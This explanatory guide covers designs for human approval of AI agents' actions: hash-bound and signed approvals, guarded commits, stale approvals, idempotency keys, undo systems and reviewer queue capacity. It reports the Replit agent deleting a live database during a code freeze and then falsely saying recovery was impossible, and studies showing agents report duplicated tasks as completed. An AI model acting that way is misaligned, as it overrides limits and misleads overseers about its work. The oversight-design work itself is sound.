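European payment law has a similar rule. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) generally requires the code that confirms an online payment to be specific to the amount and the recipient. Changing either one invalidates the code, and the payment company may accept each code only once. For a batch, the code has to be specific to the total and the named recipients. This would stop the 243-row batch, but it wouldn't catch a swap between two customers' amounts, because the total and the recipients would stay the same. A question submitted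 to the European Banking Authority raised the concern that a batch might contain thousands of account numbers. A hash avoids this problem because it is the same length for any list.

### Proving who approved, and what she saw

A hash identifies the list but doesn't show that the manager approved it. An agent that could edit the approval queue might mark its own proposal as approved. Cryptographic signatures can prevent this. In *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a proposed design for agent credentials, the approver signs a hash of the exact action using WebAuthn, the standard behind passkeys. The signed data includes a counter that only goes up, so a service can tell if the agent reuses an old approval.

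The manager could still read one thing and sign another. *I-HITL* (2026) identifies this weakness in World, a system for proving that an online user is human. World's app shows the person a description written by the agent, and nothing ties that description to the proof. In I-HITL's own design, proof of approval is valid only for the message the person approved. For the refunds, the software should produce both the packet and the hash from the same saved list, because otherwise the manager might read 240 names and sign for 243.

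### Guarded commits

The guarded-commit design by Bindschaedler and colleagues combines most of these protections. It stores each decision, with the evidence the reviewer saw, in an append-only ledger, a record to which software can add entries but whose existing entries it can't change or delete. A component called the commit adapter holds the credential. Before it acts, it checks the decision in the ledger against four conditions:

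- **Every path crosses a valid approval.** The refund plan might branch, with most refunds going to cards through Stripe and a few going by bank transfer because the card has expired. If only the card branch includes the manager's approval, the adapter blocks the transfers. It relies on the workflow software's record of which steps ran, never on the model's account.
- **The policy version is fixed.** When the run starts, the software fixes which version of the company's approval rules applies and which earlier ledger entries count. The decision must have used the same version and entries.
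- **The thing acted on is the thing approved.** The hashes must match. The batch of 243 fails here.
- **A reused approval is itself checked.** The software may apply an earlier decision to a new case only if the rules and the relevant facts match and the earlier reviewer's authority is still valid. It has to write a new record that points back to the original decision. If a fixed rule replaced the reviewer, the rule's own checks must have passed.

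If any condition fails, the adapter doesn't act. A fault in the plan or path sends the plan back for checking, while a missing or invalid approval usually leads to a new request for review.

If the policy version is fixed when a run starts, a run that started at 9:50 still follows the old rules after the company tightens them at 9:59, so somebody has to cancel the run.

The design assumes that the ledger, the adapter and the other checking software are sound. An attacker who took over only the agent could stop payments but couldn't forge an approval. Taking over the adapter would let the attacker do anything its credential allows. The design covers only one decision-maker per gate, so a company that wants two people to approve large payments would have to extend it.

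The four conditions establish that an approval covers an action, but not that the approval was wise. If the manager approves the original 240 refunds, all of them meet the conditions and the adapter pays them, including the 30 wrong ones.

### How far the tests go

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the path check on 999 synthetic plans. Some were sound, and in others they had removed the approval, used the wrong kind of approval, or included it on only some of the branches. The software accepted every sound plan and rejected every faulty one. This is a good result for a basic software test, but the researchers wrote the plans and chose the faults themselves, and nobody tried to bypass a working adapter or steal its credential.

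They also reconstructed ledger entries from 271,035 public records of past human decisions about code changes, translations and writing suggestions. The data included the item under review in 252,386 cases, and in all of them the recalculated hash matched the recorded one. They then asked how many reviews the software could have skipped, and how often the result would have differed from the person's decision.

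| Type of decision | Traces | Skipped by reusing decisions | Skipped with rules added | Disagreement among skipped, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code changes | 33,056 | 0.9% | 8.5% | About 1% |
| Translations | 236,532 | 16.8% | 25.0% | About 42% |
| Writing suggestions | 1,447 | 72.0% | 72.0% (no rule used) | About 38% |

Earlier decisions could rarely be reused for code because the change and its test results had to match an earlier case exactly. They could often be reused for writing suggestions, but they were a poor guide to what the writer wanted this time.

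The translation rule did worst. It skipped review for short passages on low-risk subjects if the draft passed vocabulary and structure checks. It raised the share of skipped reviews by 8.21 percentage points and overall disagreement by 5.20 points, so about 63% of the skips it added were disagreements (5.20 ÷ 8.21). A disagreement means that a person edited a draft the rule would have published unchanged, which doesn't prove that the draft was wrong. The researchers searched all 25,004 disagreements among skipped translations for familiar patterns and could label only 13.8%. In most of those, people had smoothed awkward phrasing or moved phrases, which the rule's checks would not detect.

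The ledger recorded which rule had skipped each review, so the researchers could trace the extra disagreements to one rule. But they didn't compare the design with any deployed system, such as the approval settings on the code-hosting site GitHub. The public data also contained no proof of the reviewers' authority, so they could test that part of the reuse check only with invented credentials. The case for guarded commits therefore rests mainly on the logic of the design, which is strong for matching hashes but weaker for reusing decisions, because reuse depends on someone correctly choosing which facts matter.

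### Approvals that go stale

A list can become outdated even if nobody changes it. Suppose someone in support refunds one of the 240 customers by hand at 9:57. The agent's list is unchanged, so its hash still matches. The design doesn't freeze records in other systems, so the batch passes all four guarded-commit conditions and the customer gets the refund twice.

Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, looked for it in 66 realistic agent tasks involving banking, travel, Slack messages and office work. In 56 of them, the agent had to read something and later act as if it hadn't changed. These were possible weaknesses, so the figure doesn't measure how often they cause agents to make mistakes.

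A model that judged pairs of tools from their descriptions found at most 25% of the vulnerable tasks. Merging the check and the action into a single tool worked better. In one set of tasks, this cut the average gap between the two from 1.70 seconds to 0.07 seconds.

Human review stretches the gap between check and action to minutes or days, and merging tools can't remove the time a person needs to read. But the payment program can repeat the check immediately before issuing each refund by looking up in Stripe whether the charge already has one. If it does, the program should skip that row. Skipping a row changes the approved list, so the manager's approval should allow the program to leave refunds out but never add any.

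An expiry time limits how much can change, in ways that no check anticipates, before the action runs. Elastic's example allows 30 minutes for the whole run, including the wait for a reviewer. Its approval step has no time limit of its own, so the request would stay open indefinitely without the limit on the run. A sample policy from Microsoft also sets a 30-minute limit and requires two approvals. Elastic suggests setting the limit to suit the action, since a decision to redirect traffic during an outage may be needed within minutes, while approval for maintenance can stay valid for hours.

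The software should check the expiry time both when the reviewer answers and when it acts. If the manager approves the refunds at 11:55, her approval expires at noon, and Stripe is unavailable until 14:00, the software shouldn't send the refunds when Stripe comes back.

### Retries that must not pay twice

If the payment program sends the 118th refund and gets no reply, Stripe may never have received the request, or it may have paid the customer and the reply was lost. The customer may get two refunds if the program retries, or nothing if it doesn't.

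An agent that checks before retrying can still repeat an action if the original request is delayed. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine models in simulated services, including billing, email and social media, over 25,930 runs. When an action had gone through and only the reply was lost, the six strongest models almost always checked first and repeated the action in just 0.5% of runs. When the original request was delayed, they repeated the action in 56% of runs. They checked, found nothing and tried again, and then the original request arrived as well.

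Li proves that no amount of checking solves this unless the maximum delay is known. Until a delayed request arrives, every check gives the same result as if the request had been lost. An agent that retries after a lost request will therefore also retry after one that is delayed long enough. Waiting two minutes worked in 99% of runs when the delay was always 90 seconds. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour worked in only 84%.

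The better solution is an idempotency key, a label the software attaches to a request. The service carries out a request with a given key at most once and returns the original result for any repeat. When Li added optional keys to every tool that needed them, the duplicate rate for four models fell from 61% to 9% for delayed requests, and from 74% to 7% when the network delivered a request twice.

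The remaining duplicates came from agents that left the key off the first attempt or changed it when they retried. None of the 432 delayed requests that agents retried with the original key produced a duplicate. In two retries the agent made up a new key, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both produced duplicates. Having the payment program create the keys is safer.

In guarded commits, the adapter derives the key from the hash of the decision record. But one approval covers 240 refunds, and Li's simulated billing service, like Stripe, rejected a repeated key if the details differed. The adapter would therefore need a separate key for each refund, perhaps made from the decision's hash and the original charge number. If a payment goes through but its record never reaches the ledger, the design blocks further payments to the same target or requires a new review.

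Some tools, such as Li's simulated email service, don't accept keys. Across all the tools, ordinary software that retries automatically cut the share of runs with no missing or repeated actions from 72% to 50%. If it's unclear whether a letter was sent and the email tool has no keys, the program should stop and have a person find out. When agents had no way to check an action's status themselves, they asked the human operator in 87% of cases, and they duplicated the action less often than when they could check.

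The manager can't rely on the agent to tell her about a double payment, because in 90% of the runs with a duplicate in Li's study, the agent reported the task as completed. She should compare the approved list with Stripe's records after the run. The study used simulated services, so real rates will differ, but the argument for keys doesn't depend on the rates.

### Waiting for days

If the manager is on holiday, a request may wait a week. A program that stays running until she answers will lose the request if its server restarts. The software should instead save the proposal and its place in the workflow, shut the agent down, and continue when the decision arrives. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* describes an approval step that can stay open for months without keeping an agent running. Anthropic's hosted service saves the log of each session outside the program that runs the agent,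 so a new copy can resume from the last recorded event. If the manager approves the refunds, the payment program can issue them without restarting the agent.

Somebody also needs to notice when a request has been waiting a long time. Cloudflare's examples send a reminder after four hours, escalate to a manager after 24 hours and stop waiting after seven days. Elastic recommends a shared view of pending requests that shows their age, owner, severity and target, because requests can otherwise pile up unseen.

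Code copied from an example may not stop when the wait for approval times out, which is one more reason to test a request that nobody answers. Cloudflare's timeout-handling example checks whether an approval came back and stops with an error if none did. Its shorter introductory example omits that check and processes the expense right after the waiting step.

Seven days may be reasonable for an expense claim, whose facts rarely change. But a list of overcharged customers can go out of date in that time, because support staff may refund some of them by hand and others may dispute the charge with their bank. If the manager comes back to a week-old refund request, the agent should search the billing records again and send her a new list.

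## When can an undo or a delay replace prior approval?

When refund requests wait a week for a manager who is on holiday, the delay stops 30 wrong refunds but also keeps 210 customers from money the company owes them. If the company could reliably undo the agent's actions, the agent could act at once and the manager could check its work afterwards.

### The case for acting first

Most of what agents do is harmless, so most approvals only delay good actions. Approving each step also becomes less practical as tasks grow. Anthropic found signs of human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones.

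Long before AI agents existed, the interface designer Aza Raskin made a similar argument in *Never Use a Warning When you Mean Undo*, published in A List Apart. He recommends that software let an action happen and offer an undo instead of a warning. People who have clicked "OK" many times will click it again by habit, even when they are about to lose their work, and he thinks louder warnings only make people dismiss them faster. The game Guild Wars made players type a character's name before deleting it, but Raskin argues that this draws their attention to the typing and away from the decision.

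A reliable undo also moves the commit point later. If a deleted database stays recoverable for 48 hours, the commit point comes when that period ends, so a person who checks the next morning can still prevent permanent loss.

Raskin's users, however, are undoing their own mistakes, which they usually notice at once. When an agent deletes the wrong email, its supervisor may not know that anything happened.

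The earlier cost rule can be adapted to compare the two approaches. If the same reviewer checks the action either before or after it happens, acting first is cheaper when

d > p × c × L × (1 − q × u)

As before, d is the loss caused by the delay, p is the chance that the action is harmful, and c is the reviewer's catch rate. L is now the loss if nobody undoes the action. The new terms are q, the chance that the reviewer checks the action before the undo expires, and u, the share of the loss that the undo recovers. The right-hand side is the extra loss from checking afterwards.

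For the earlier $20,000 action, one in 200 is harmful and the reviewer catches half of those, so prior review prevents an average loss of $50 per action. If the delay costs $2, acting first is cheaper only if q × u is above 96%. A reviewer who looks in time nine times out of ten isn't reliable enough, even with a perfect undo. For the $200 action, prior review prevents an average loss of only $0.50, so acting first is cheaper even with no undo.

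Waghmare and Sufi suggest tiers similar to AWS's, but add that the agent may act without asking if a compensating action has a known, limited cost and the agent stays within a budget that someone approved in advance.

### What each technique restores

| Technique | How it works | What people can get back |
|---|---|---|
| Draft or branch | The agent works on a separate copy | Everything, by discarding the copy |
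| Dry run | Software shows a change without making it | Nothing needs restoring yet |
| Snapshot | Software saves the current state before the agent acts | The saved state, possibly at the expense of later work |
| Delay | Software accepts an action but carries it out later | Everything, until the delay ends |
| Compensating actions | A second action offsets each completed one | A similar state, often with something left over |

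Database branches can make it safe to try out a recovery as well as a change. Neon, which supplies databases to the coding platform Replit, creates a branch when a user wants to preview an app as it was three days ago. The preview reads from and writes to that branch, so nothing the user does there affects the live database.

Railway, the hosting provider in the PocketOS case, offers a kind of dry run. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* explains that Railway collects proposed changes to a project, shows the user what would differ, and applies the changes only when the user deploys them. This is still prior approval, but it gives the user a better review packet.

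A snapshot helps only if the software takes it before the action. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, when the software couldn't save a file's contents, it treated the edit as irreversible and withheld it. Their most careful database undo kept other people's later changes but left conflicts for a person to resolve, as did the merging of file edits described earlier.

Delays suit emails and payments, because restoring a snapshot can't reverse them once they are sent. Delaying an action is like storing it as a pending proposal, except that it goes ahead if nobody objects.

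### Chains of compensating actions

Some tasks take too many steps to hold back or reverse as one unit. The saga pattern handles them by offsetting the completed steps if a later one fails. It began in databases, where a long transaction can tie up records that other users need. *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed splitting a long transaction into short ones that other work can run between.

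Suppose each refund has three steps: add a credit to the customer's account, pay the customer through Stripe and send a letter. If the payment fails, the software removes the credit. If sending the letter fails, the software would have to recover the payment before removing the credit. Such compensating actions generally run in reverse order because later steps may depend on earlier ones.

Several recent systems apply this idea to agents. In *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026), a recovery manager outside the model keeps a log of completed actions. When a step fails, the manager retries it if the fault looks temporary, then asks the model for an alternative. If neither works, it runs the compensating actions. *POLAR* (2026) describes two other designs. SagaLLM prepares the compensating actions while it builds the workflow, and STRATUS uses a severity score to decide whether to keep or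 reverse a group of actions.

A saga normally starts compensating when a step fails. If all 240 refunds go through, the saga has succeeded, even though 30 of them should never have been paid, so somebody still has to notice the mistake and start the reversal.

Reversal is harder when several agents work at once. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) warns that undoing one agent's work may require coordination with the others. It also requires explicit authorisation for actions that nobody can compensate for.

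### An undo system for agents

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, calls rollback "the rarest capability" and finds that undoing outside effects such as payments is rarer still. In *Planarian*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a system that can undo changes to both an agent's sandbox and a remote database.

For the sandbox, Planarian saves the files and running programs. For the database, it places a proxy between the agent and the service, which works as follows:

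1. The proxy checks whether it can make the request reversible, and rejects the request if it can't.
2. It saves the original rows, makes the change and records which rows changed, all in one transaction.
3. It adds a compensating action to a log.
4. When someone asks for a rollback, it runs the logged actions in reverse order, and Planarian restores the sandbox.

The researchers measured how much time this added to three sets of tasks and compared it with saving a full copy of the sandbox at every snapshot.

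| Tasks | Time added by Planarian | Time added by full copies |
|---|---|---|
| 9 system administration tasks | 1% | 20% |
| 16 software build and configuration tasks | Under 3% | 59% |
| 50 database tasks | 3% | Not tested |

These results suggest that undo can have low enough overhead to leave on all the time. But the tests replayed recorded tool calls, so they don't show how often people would notice a mistake and reverse it. The prototype can undo remote changes only in SQL databases, and it assumes that nobody else is changing the same data, which often wouldn't be true of a company's billing records.

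Rejecting irreversible requests is useful in itself. A company could instead send them to a manager for approval, so that the manager reviews only what the software can't undo.

### What an undo cannot reach

An undo can't take back information that someone has already seen, whether in a letter or in disclosed data. If an agent shares a customer list through a public link, removing the link ten minutes later restores the access settings, but anyone who opened it may have a copy.

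An action that looks like reading can disclose data, because an agent that requests a web page may include private information in the request. Waghmare and Sufi tested a guard that requires approval for such requests once the agent has read data, unless the destination is on an approved list. They applied it to recorded runs, including 29 successful attacks in which they could identify the harmful action. The guard would have stopped for approval before that action in all 29, compared with 18 for a simpler rule based on whether a tool reads or writes. In 1,209 harmless runs, it would have required approval 1,904 times, nine more than the simpler rule. All the runs used one older model, and the entire improvement came from treating web requests as possible leaks.

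Money sent to a third party is also hard to recover. Rubrik sells a "rewind" feature for agents' changes to files, databases and code. In IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* (2026), the company's Devvret Rishi warns that bank transfers and other actions outside the customer's own systems are harder to undo.

Later decisions can spread an error beyond the original action. Suppose the accounting system records the $18,600 in refunds and a director cancels a purchase because cash looks short. Recovering the mistaken refunds doesn't restore the purchase. An undo can also erase later work without anyone noticing, as in the file tests. In another of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, deleting a table that the agent had created erased a row that somebody had added later. The database then matched its original state, so a check against the original would have shown a perfect recovery.

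Restoring an agent to an earlier state can also cause it to repeat actions. Zhai and colleagues explain that software can always remove recent events from an agent's context but can reverse only some of the agent's changes to the world. If the company restores the refund agent to a copy saved at 9:59, the agent has no record of the payments it made at 10:00 and may make them again. Wang and colleagues cite several studies of this problem. Software can avoid it by keeping a separate record of the actions that have already taken effect. Planarian leaves the agent's context in place and adds a note about the rollback.

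### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying out Replit's coding agent when it deleted his live database. The agent was under a "code and action freeze" and was supposed to make no changes. According to Fortune (2025), the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database, according to a post of his quoted by the AI Incident Database. He tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. Fortune describes the recovery as manual, while Replit's spokesperson told IT Brew that the data came back through "checkpoints", which are saved versions of the project. The spokesperson said the agent had "hallucinated" that restoring the data was impossible. According to Replit's documentation,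 as quoted by The Stack, a rollback included database changes.

The false answer could have made a recoverable deletion permanent. According to its *Data recovery*, Replit now keeps 7 or 28 days of history for live databases, depending on the customer's plan. If customers believed the agent, they could let that period run out without trying the restore.

Replit has since made the agent search its documentation to give users more accurate information about recovery. It also separated development databases from live ones and, according to SaaStr, restricted the agent to the development databases by default. Separating the databases protects better because it works even when the agent gives a wrong answer.

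### When to rely on an undo

A company should rely on an undo only after testing it through the same route the agent uses. Railway's dashboard kept deleted data for 48 hours, but its programming interface deleted data immediately. PocketOS's agent deleted data through the programming interface, and the same request also made the backups look unavailable. When another customer asked for help after deleting data on 13 April 2026, a Railway employee replied in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that the recovery window covered only deletions made in the dashboard. Railway says that it later recovered all of PocketOS's data and that both routes now keep deleted data for 48 hours.

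A test of an undo should also check that it restores everything. Replit warns that restoring a live database doesn't restore the app's code, and that rolling back the app doesn't restore the live database. Waghmare and Sufi found that reopening a closed browser tab recovered unsaved text from a simple form in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. None of the three recovered text from a more elaborate editor.

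The undo also has to work without the agent that made the mistake. The agent shouldn't be able to delete the backups or shorten the recovery period, and a person should be able to start the restore without going through it. An agent that does a task well may still be bad at recovering from a fault. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two small open models on business tasks such as renewing subscriptions. The models succeeded 84% of the time when nothing went wrong. When a service carried out a request but its reply was lost, they recovered in only 47% of the cases they could otherwise complete. *UndoBench* found a similar gap in commercial models.

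Keeping a log alone didn't help much in that study. One recovery method recorded the agent's actions but had no prepared way to reverse them and couldn't check whether a request had gone through. It recovered in 44% of cases, against 43% for trying again. In IT Brew's article, Avinash Rajeev of the consultancy PwC recommends making critical changes with ordinary scripts, which can save an "undo file" with the original state or the exact steps needed to restore it.

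Finally, somebody has to look before the undo expires, and it has to be a particular person's job.

### A 24-hour hold on the refunds

Suppose the agent finishes its list at 10:00 on Monday. The payment program holds the 240 refunds and letters until 10:00 on Tuesday, then sends any that nobody has cancelled. Cancelling a row before then prevents both the payment and the letter.

During the half hour she has set aside at 15:00 on Monday, the finance manager cancels the $4,200 refund. She also opens a few of the 71 price increases, sees the mistake and cancels all 71. On Tuesday the program sends the other 168 refunds, worth $9,870. The hold has worked, but those customers waited a day for money that an approval on Monday could have released at once.

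Now suppose the company sends the notice to a shared finance inbox. Three people see it, and each assumes that one of the others will check the list. At 10:00 on Tuesday all 240 refunds go out, including about $6,050 in mistaken payments, along with 30 letters telling customers to keep the money. The company has delayed 210 correct refunds by a day without stopping any of the mistaken ones.

| Design | If the manager checks on Monday | If nobody checks |
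|---|---|---|
| Approval gate | 168 refunds go out when she approves them | Nothing goes out, and 210 customers keep waiting |
| 24-hour hold | 168 refunds go out on Tuesday | All 240 go out, 30 of them by mistake |
| Hold for double payments, gate for the rest | 168 refunds go out on Tuesday | The same 168 go out, and the other 72 wait |

The mixed design fits best here. Software can confirm a double payment from Stripe's records, so the company risks little by letting those refunds go ahead if the reviewer doesn't answer. The price increases depend on a judgement that the software can't check, and the $4,200 refund is too large and unusual to release by default.

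The hold still needs a named reviewer, a deputy, and an alert that goes off if neither has opened the list an hour before release. It should also count only working hours. Otherwise, a list that the agent finishes at 16:00 on Friday will go out on Saturday afternoon, when nobody is in the office to stop it.

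## How can human review keep pace with fast agents?

A finance manager can easily check one list of refunds on a Monday afternoon. Suppose her company now runs ten agents that issue refunds, change orders and write to suppliers, and she has to approve their riskier actions as they come up. She can answer 50 requests an hour, or one every 72 seconds, and each agent sends four an hour, for a total of 40. Although she can answer requests faster than they arrive, the average request still takes six minutes to get an answer.

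### Why requests wait when the reviewer has spare time

Requests don't arrive evenly. Three may come in the same minute, and she can't use an earlier quiet spell to answer them in advance. In the simplest model of a queue, the average time from sending a request to getting an answer is

T = 1 / (μ − λ)

Here μ is the number of requests she can answer in an hour and λ is the number that arrive. With ten agents, T is 1/(50 − 40) of an hour, or six minutes. The review takes 1.2 minutes of that, and the rest is waiting.

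| Agents | Requests per hour | Share of her time in use | Average time to an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 40% | 2 minutes |
| 8 | 32 | 64% | 3.3 minutes |
| 10 | 40 | 80% | 6 minutes |
| 12 | 48 | 96% | 30 minutes |
| 13 | 52 | Over 100% | Grows without limit |

Adding two agents makes the wait for review five times as long, and adding a third overloads the system. A company that adds agents one at a time will see little change for a while, and then its review process will suddenly fail.

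The formula holds only if requests arrive at random and independently of each other, most reviews are short and a few are long, and one reviewer answers in order, without breaks. It also requires that nobody withdraws a request and that the agents keep sending at the same rate however long the answers take.

Some of these assumptions are pessimistic. If every review took exactly 72 seconds, the average with ten agents would fall to 3.6 minutes. Others are much too optimistic. If the manager takes an hour for lunch, she comes back to about 40 requests. She can clear them only ten an hour faster than new ones arrive, so she needs about four hours to catch up.

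When agents work together, the least safe assumption is that they ask for help independently. An outage at the payment processor could make all ten ask in the same minute, and the last would wait 12 minutes even if the queue had been empty. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists oversight that becomes overloaded before people can intervene among the failures of such systems. It also points out that an organisation loses direct control once its agents deal with other organisations' agents. The company can slow down its own agents, but not a supplier's agents that keep sending them disputed invoices.

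### What an agent does in six minutes

If an agent acts every five seconds and keeps working while it waits for review, it takes 72 actions during the average wait of six minutes. If those actions are refunds of $77.50, the average in the running example, it pays out $5,580 before the manager answers. In this model, one request in 20 takes more than 18 minutes, enough time for at least 216 actions.

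With twelve agents, the average wait for the manager's answer is 30 minutes. An agent paying one customer every five seconds would finish all 240 refunds in 20 minutes, so the answer about the first refund would typically arrive ten minutes after the last refund was paid.

### How many agents can one person oversee?

Robotics researchers worked on this question long before language models could use tools. In 2004, Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, proposed a formula for the number of robots one person can control at the same time:

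FO = AT / IT

FO is the fan-out, AT (activity time) is how long a robot makes useful progress after an instruction, and IT (interaction time) is how long the person spends on the robot each time. Each of the company's agents sends a request every 15 minutes that takes 1.2 minutes to answer, so the fan-out is 15/1.2, or 12.5 agents. That matches the queue, because 12.5 agents would send 50 requests an hour, the most a reviewer can answer at 1.2 minutes each.

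Later work often uses a slightly different version. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, give it as

FO = NT / IT + 1

Neglect time (NT) is how long a machine can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. If an agent works for 15 minutes and then stops until it gets an answer, this version gives 13.5 agents. The extra agent is the one whose request the manager is reading. Olsen and Wood count only machines that are making progress, so their version excludes a stopped agent. The two versions agree for a machine that keeps working while the person deals with it, because then AT = NT + IT.

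Either number is an upper limit. Olsen and Wood expected interaction time to grow with the number of robots, because the person has to work out which robot needs attention and remember what it was doing. They also found that neglect time was hard to measure in advance. Simulated robots could run alone for much longer than people left them alone in practice, because users stepped in early when they expected a problem or didn't trust the robot. For the same reason, a company that tests how long its agents can run unattended may overestimate how many one person can supervise.

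Cummings and Mitchell added the time a machine spends waiting for attention, WT:

FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

If the manager takes a minute to notice each request, her limit falls from 13.5 agents to 7.8. In Cummings and Mitchell's study of people supervising four simulated military drones, including waiting time reduced the predicted capacity by up to 67%, mainly because operators lost track of what was happening. The reduction was still 36% when the drones were so automated that operators handled only exceptions, which is how many companies plan to supervise agents. Delay may matter less for a blocked refund, which only arrives late, than for a drone, which can miss its target while it waits.

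They also cite several studies in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. For the manager, 70% is 35 requests an hour, so the company should plan for eight agents rather than twelve.

Frequent check-ins lower the fan-out, the number of agents one person can supervise, much further. Wang and colleagues cite a study of 86 deployed systems in which 68% ran at most ten steps before a person intervened. If each step took five seconds and each intervention took 72 seconds, ten steps between interventions would give a fan-out of about 0.7, so one person couldn't keep even one agent busy.

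### The remedies and what they cost

The table shows what each remedy would do for the company with twelve agents, where the average request takes 30 minutes.

| Remedy | Average time to an answer | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Block each agent until it has an answer | 3.4 minutes | Each agent is idle for about 19% of its time |
| Cap each agent at one refund a minute | 30 minutes, but at most 30 refunds in that time instead of 360 | A list of 240 takes four hours instead of 20 minutes |
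| Let agents do other work while they wait | 30 minutes | Wasted work if the answer is no |
| Send three requests an hour per agent instead of four | 4.3 minutes | Nobody reviews the actions that no longer need a request |
| Add a second reviewer who shares the queue | 1.6 minutes | Another salary, with both reviewers busy less than half the time |
| Refuse requests that nobody answers in time | Never longer than the deadline | Good actions fail |

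**Blocking** prevents the action and also shortens the queue, because a waiting agent sends no new requests. The figure in the table assumes that each agent works for 15 minutes between requests. With twenty blocked agents, the queue still wouldn't grow without limit, but the average answer would take about nine minutes and each agent would be idle 38% of the time. The company would have two thirds more agents than before but get only about a quarter more requests answered. Olsen and Wood describe a similar plateau, where the person's attention is fully occupied and extra robots add nothing.

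Idle agents are expensive in a competitive business. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report by the research organisation Apollo Research, quotes Anthropic as saying that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. That figure may include waiting for new instructions as well as approvals, so it doesn't measure only the delay caused by review. Still, it helps explain why companies want people to do less of the checking.

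**A rate cap** limits the damage without preventing it. The number of actions an agent can take before a reviewer answers is at most its permitted rate multiplied by the wait, so the company can choose a cap by deciding how much loss it could accept. The cap should cover all the agents together, because ten agents that each keep to one refund a minute can still issue 60 in six minutes. Tightening the cap automatically when the review queue gets long would also help, but companies may not be ready for that. In The Business Times, Wei You Pan describes asking a bank executive whether the limits on what an agent may do could be adjusted while it was working. The executive found the question hard and said the bank would have to study it further.

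**Other work** keeps the agents busy, but they go on sending requests while earlier ones wait, which was the worst property of the queue. Thirteen agents working this way would overwhelm the manager, though she could handle thirteen blocked ones. An agent may also build on something she is about to reject, for example by drafting 240 letters for a list with 30 mistakes. A reasonable compromise is to make each agent stop once it has two unanswered requests. Any work it does while waiting for an answer should not depend on that answer and should be easy to throw away.

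**Sending fewer requests** is often the best first step, because a small cut makes a big difference near the limit. Suppose an agent acted every five seconds and asked for approval 720 times in 10,000 actions, the rate in one OpenAI count. It would send about 52 requests an hour, so the manager couldn't keep up with even one agent. If it asked only before irreversible actions, and these made up 0.8% of its actions, as in Anthropic's sample, it would send about six an hour. She could then oversee six agents and stay just under the 70% mark. An agent whose whole job is paying people would need approval far more often.

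A sandbox reduces the number of review requests by making more actions harmless, but Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance because developers have to configure each new capability. Combining requests into one packet, as with the 240 refunds, also shortens the queue, although a packet of 240 takes much longer than 72 seconds to read.

A second reviewer helps far more than the doubled capacity suggests. Each reviewer is busy only 48% of the time, so they can answer requests quickly, though the slack can look like waste in a budget. The two should draw from one queue. If each took six of the twelve agents, the average time to an answer would be 2.3 minutes instead of 1.6, because one could be idle while the other had a backlog. They also need shared rules, or the decision on a request may depend on who picks it up.

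A seventh option, which needs nobody's approval, is to read faster. If the manager spent 60 seconds on each request instead of 72, the average wait with twelve agents would fall from 30 minutes to five. An overloaded reviewer is likely to speed up without being told, and the queue will look better when she does. But her catch rate may fall, and attention can also fade over a long session, and the waiting times won't show either change.

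### What should happen when time runs out?

Suppose the company grows to twenty agents that don't stop while they wait. They send 80 requests an hour, and the manager can answer 50 at most. At least 30 requests an hour will therefore reach their deadline unanswered.

If the software approves those 30, at least 37.5% of the actions that were supposed to need a person's approval go ahead without it. A reviewer who stops half the harmful actions she sees would then stop at most 31% of all harmful actions. As the agents get busier, people review a smaller share of their actions, just when the company needs review most. A faulty agent that flooded the queue with hundreds of requests would get most of them approved, and an attacker could do the same on purpose.

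Refusing actions by default prevents them from taking effect without human review. Customers who have to wait will complain, and the complaints show the company that it needs another reviewer or fewer agents. Automatic approvals cause no such complaints, so the company can miss the shortage of reviewers until one of those approvals goes badly wrong.

The software should record these requests as "expired" rather than "rejected", so nobody mistakes a missed deadline for a judgement on the action. It should also stop the agents from resubmitting them automatically, or the same 30 requests will return to the queue a minute later.

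Refusing by default isn't always safe. If an agent asks to freeze an account after signs of fraud, doing nothing could let the money leave. The default should be whichever outcome is easier to correct, which here is probably a temporary freeze that a person checks later. Automatic release makes sense only for actions the company would have allowed without any review, such as those involving double payments that software had already confirmed against Stripe's records.

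### What a software company did when its output doubled

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3. The company's total rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled.

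| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| A human approval without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The total number of pull requests tripled, while the number that got a written comment rose by roughly two thirds. The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, but the number she approved silently roughly doubled. This is consistent with reviewers having too much to read, but it doesn't prove they were careless, because a reviewer can read a pull request carefully and approve it without comment.

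The study measured how long pull requests took from the first saved change to the end of the process. The time exceeded by the slowest tenth rose to about 66 hours in 2025, then fell in early 2026. For pull requests with a written human review, however, that threshold peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026, compared with about 63 before the surge. The overall queue sped up because more work skipped careful human review. A company should therefore measure the wait for requests that a person examines, and report it alongside the share of requests that nobody examines.

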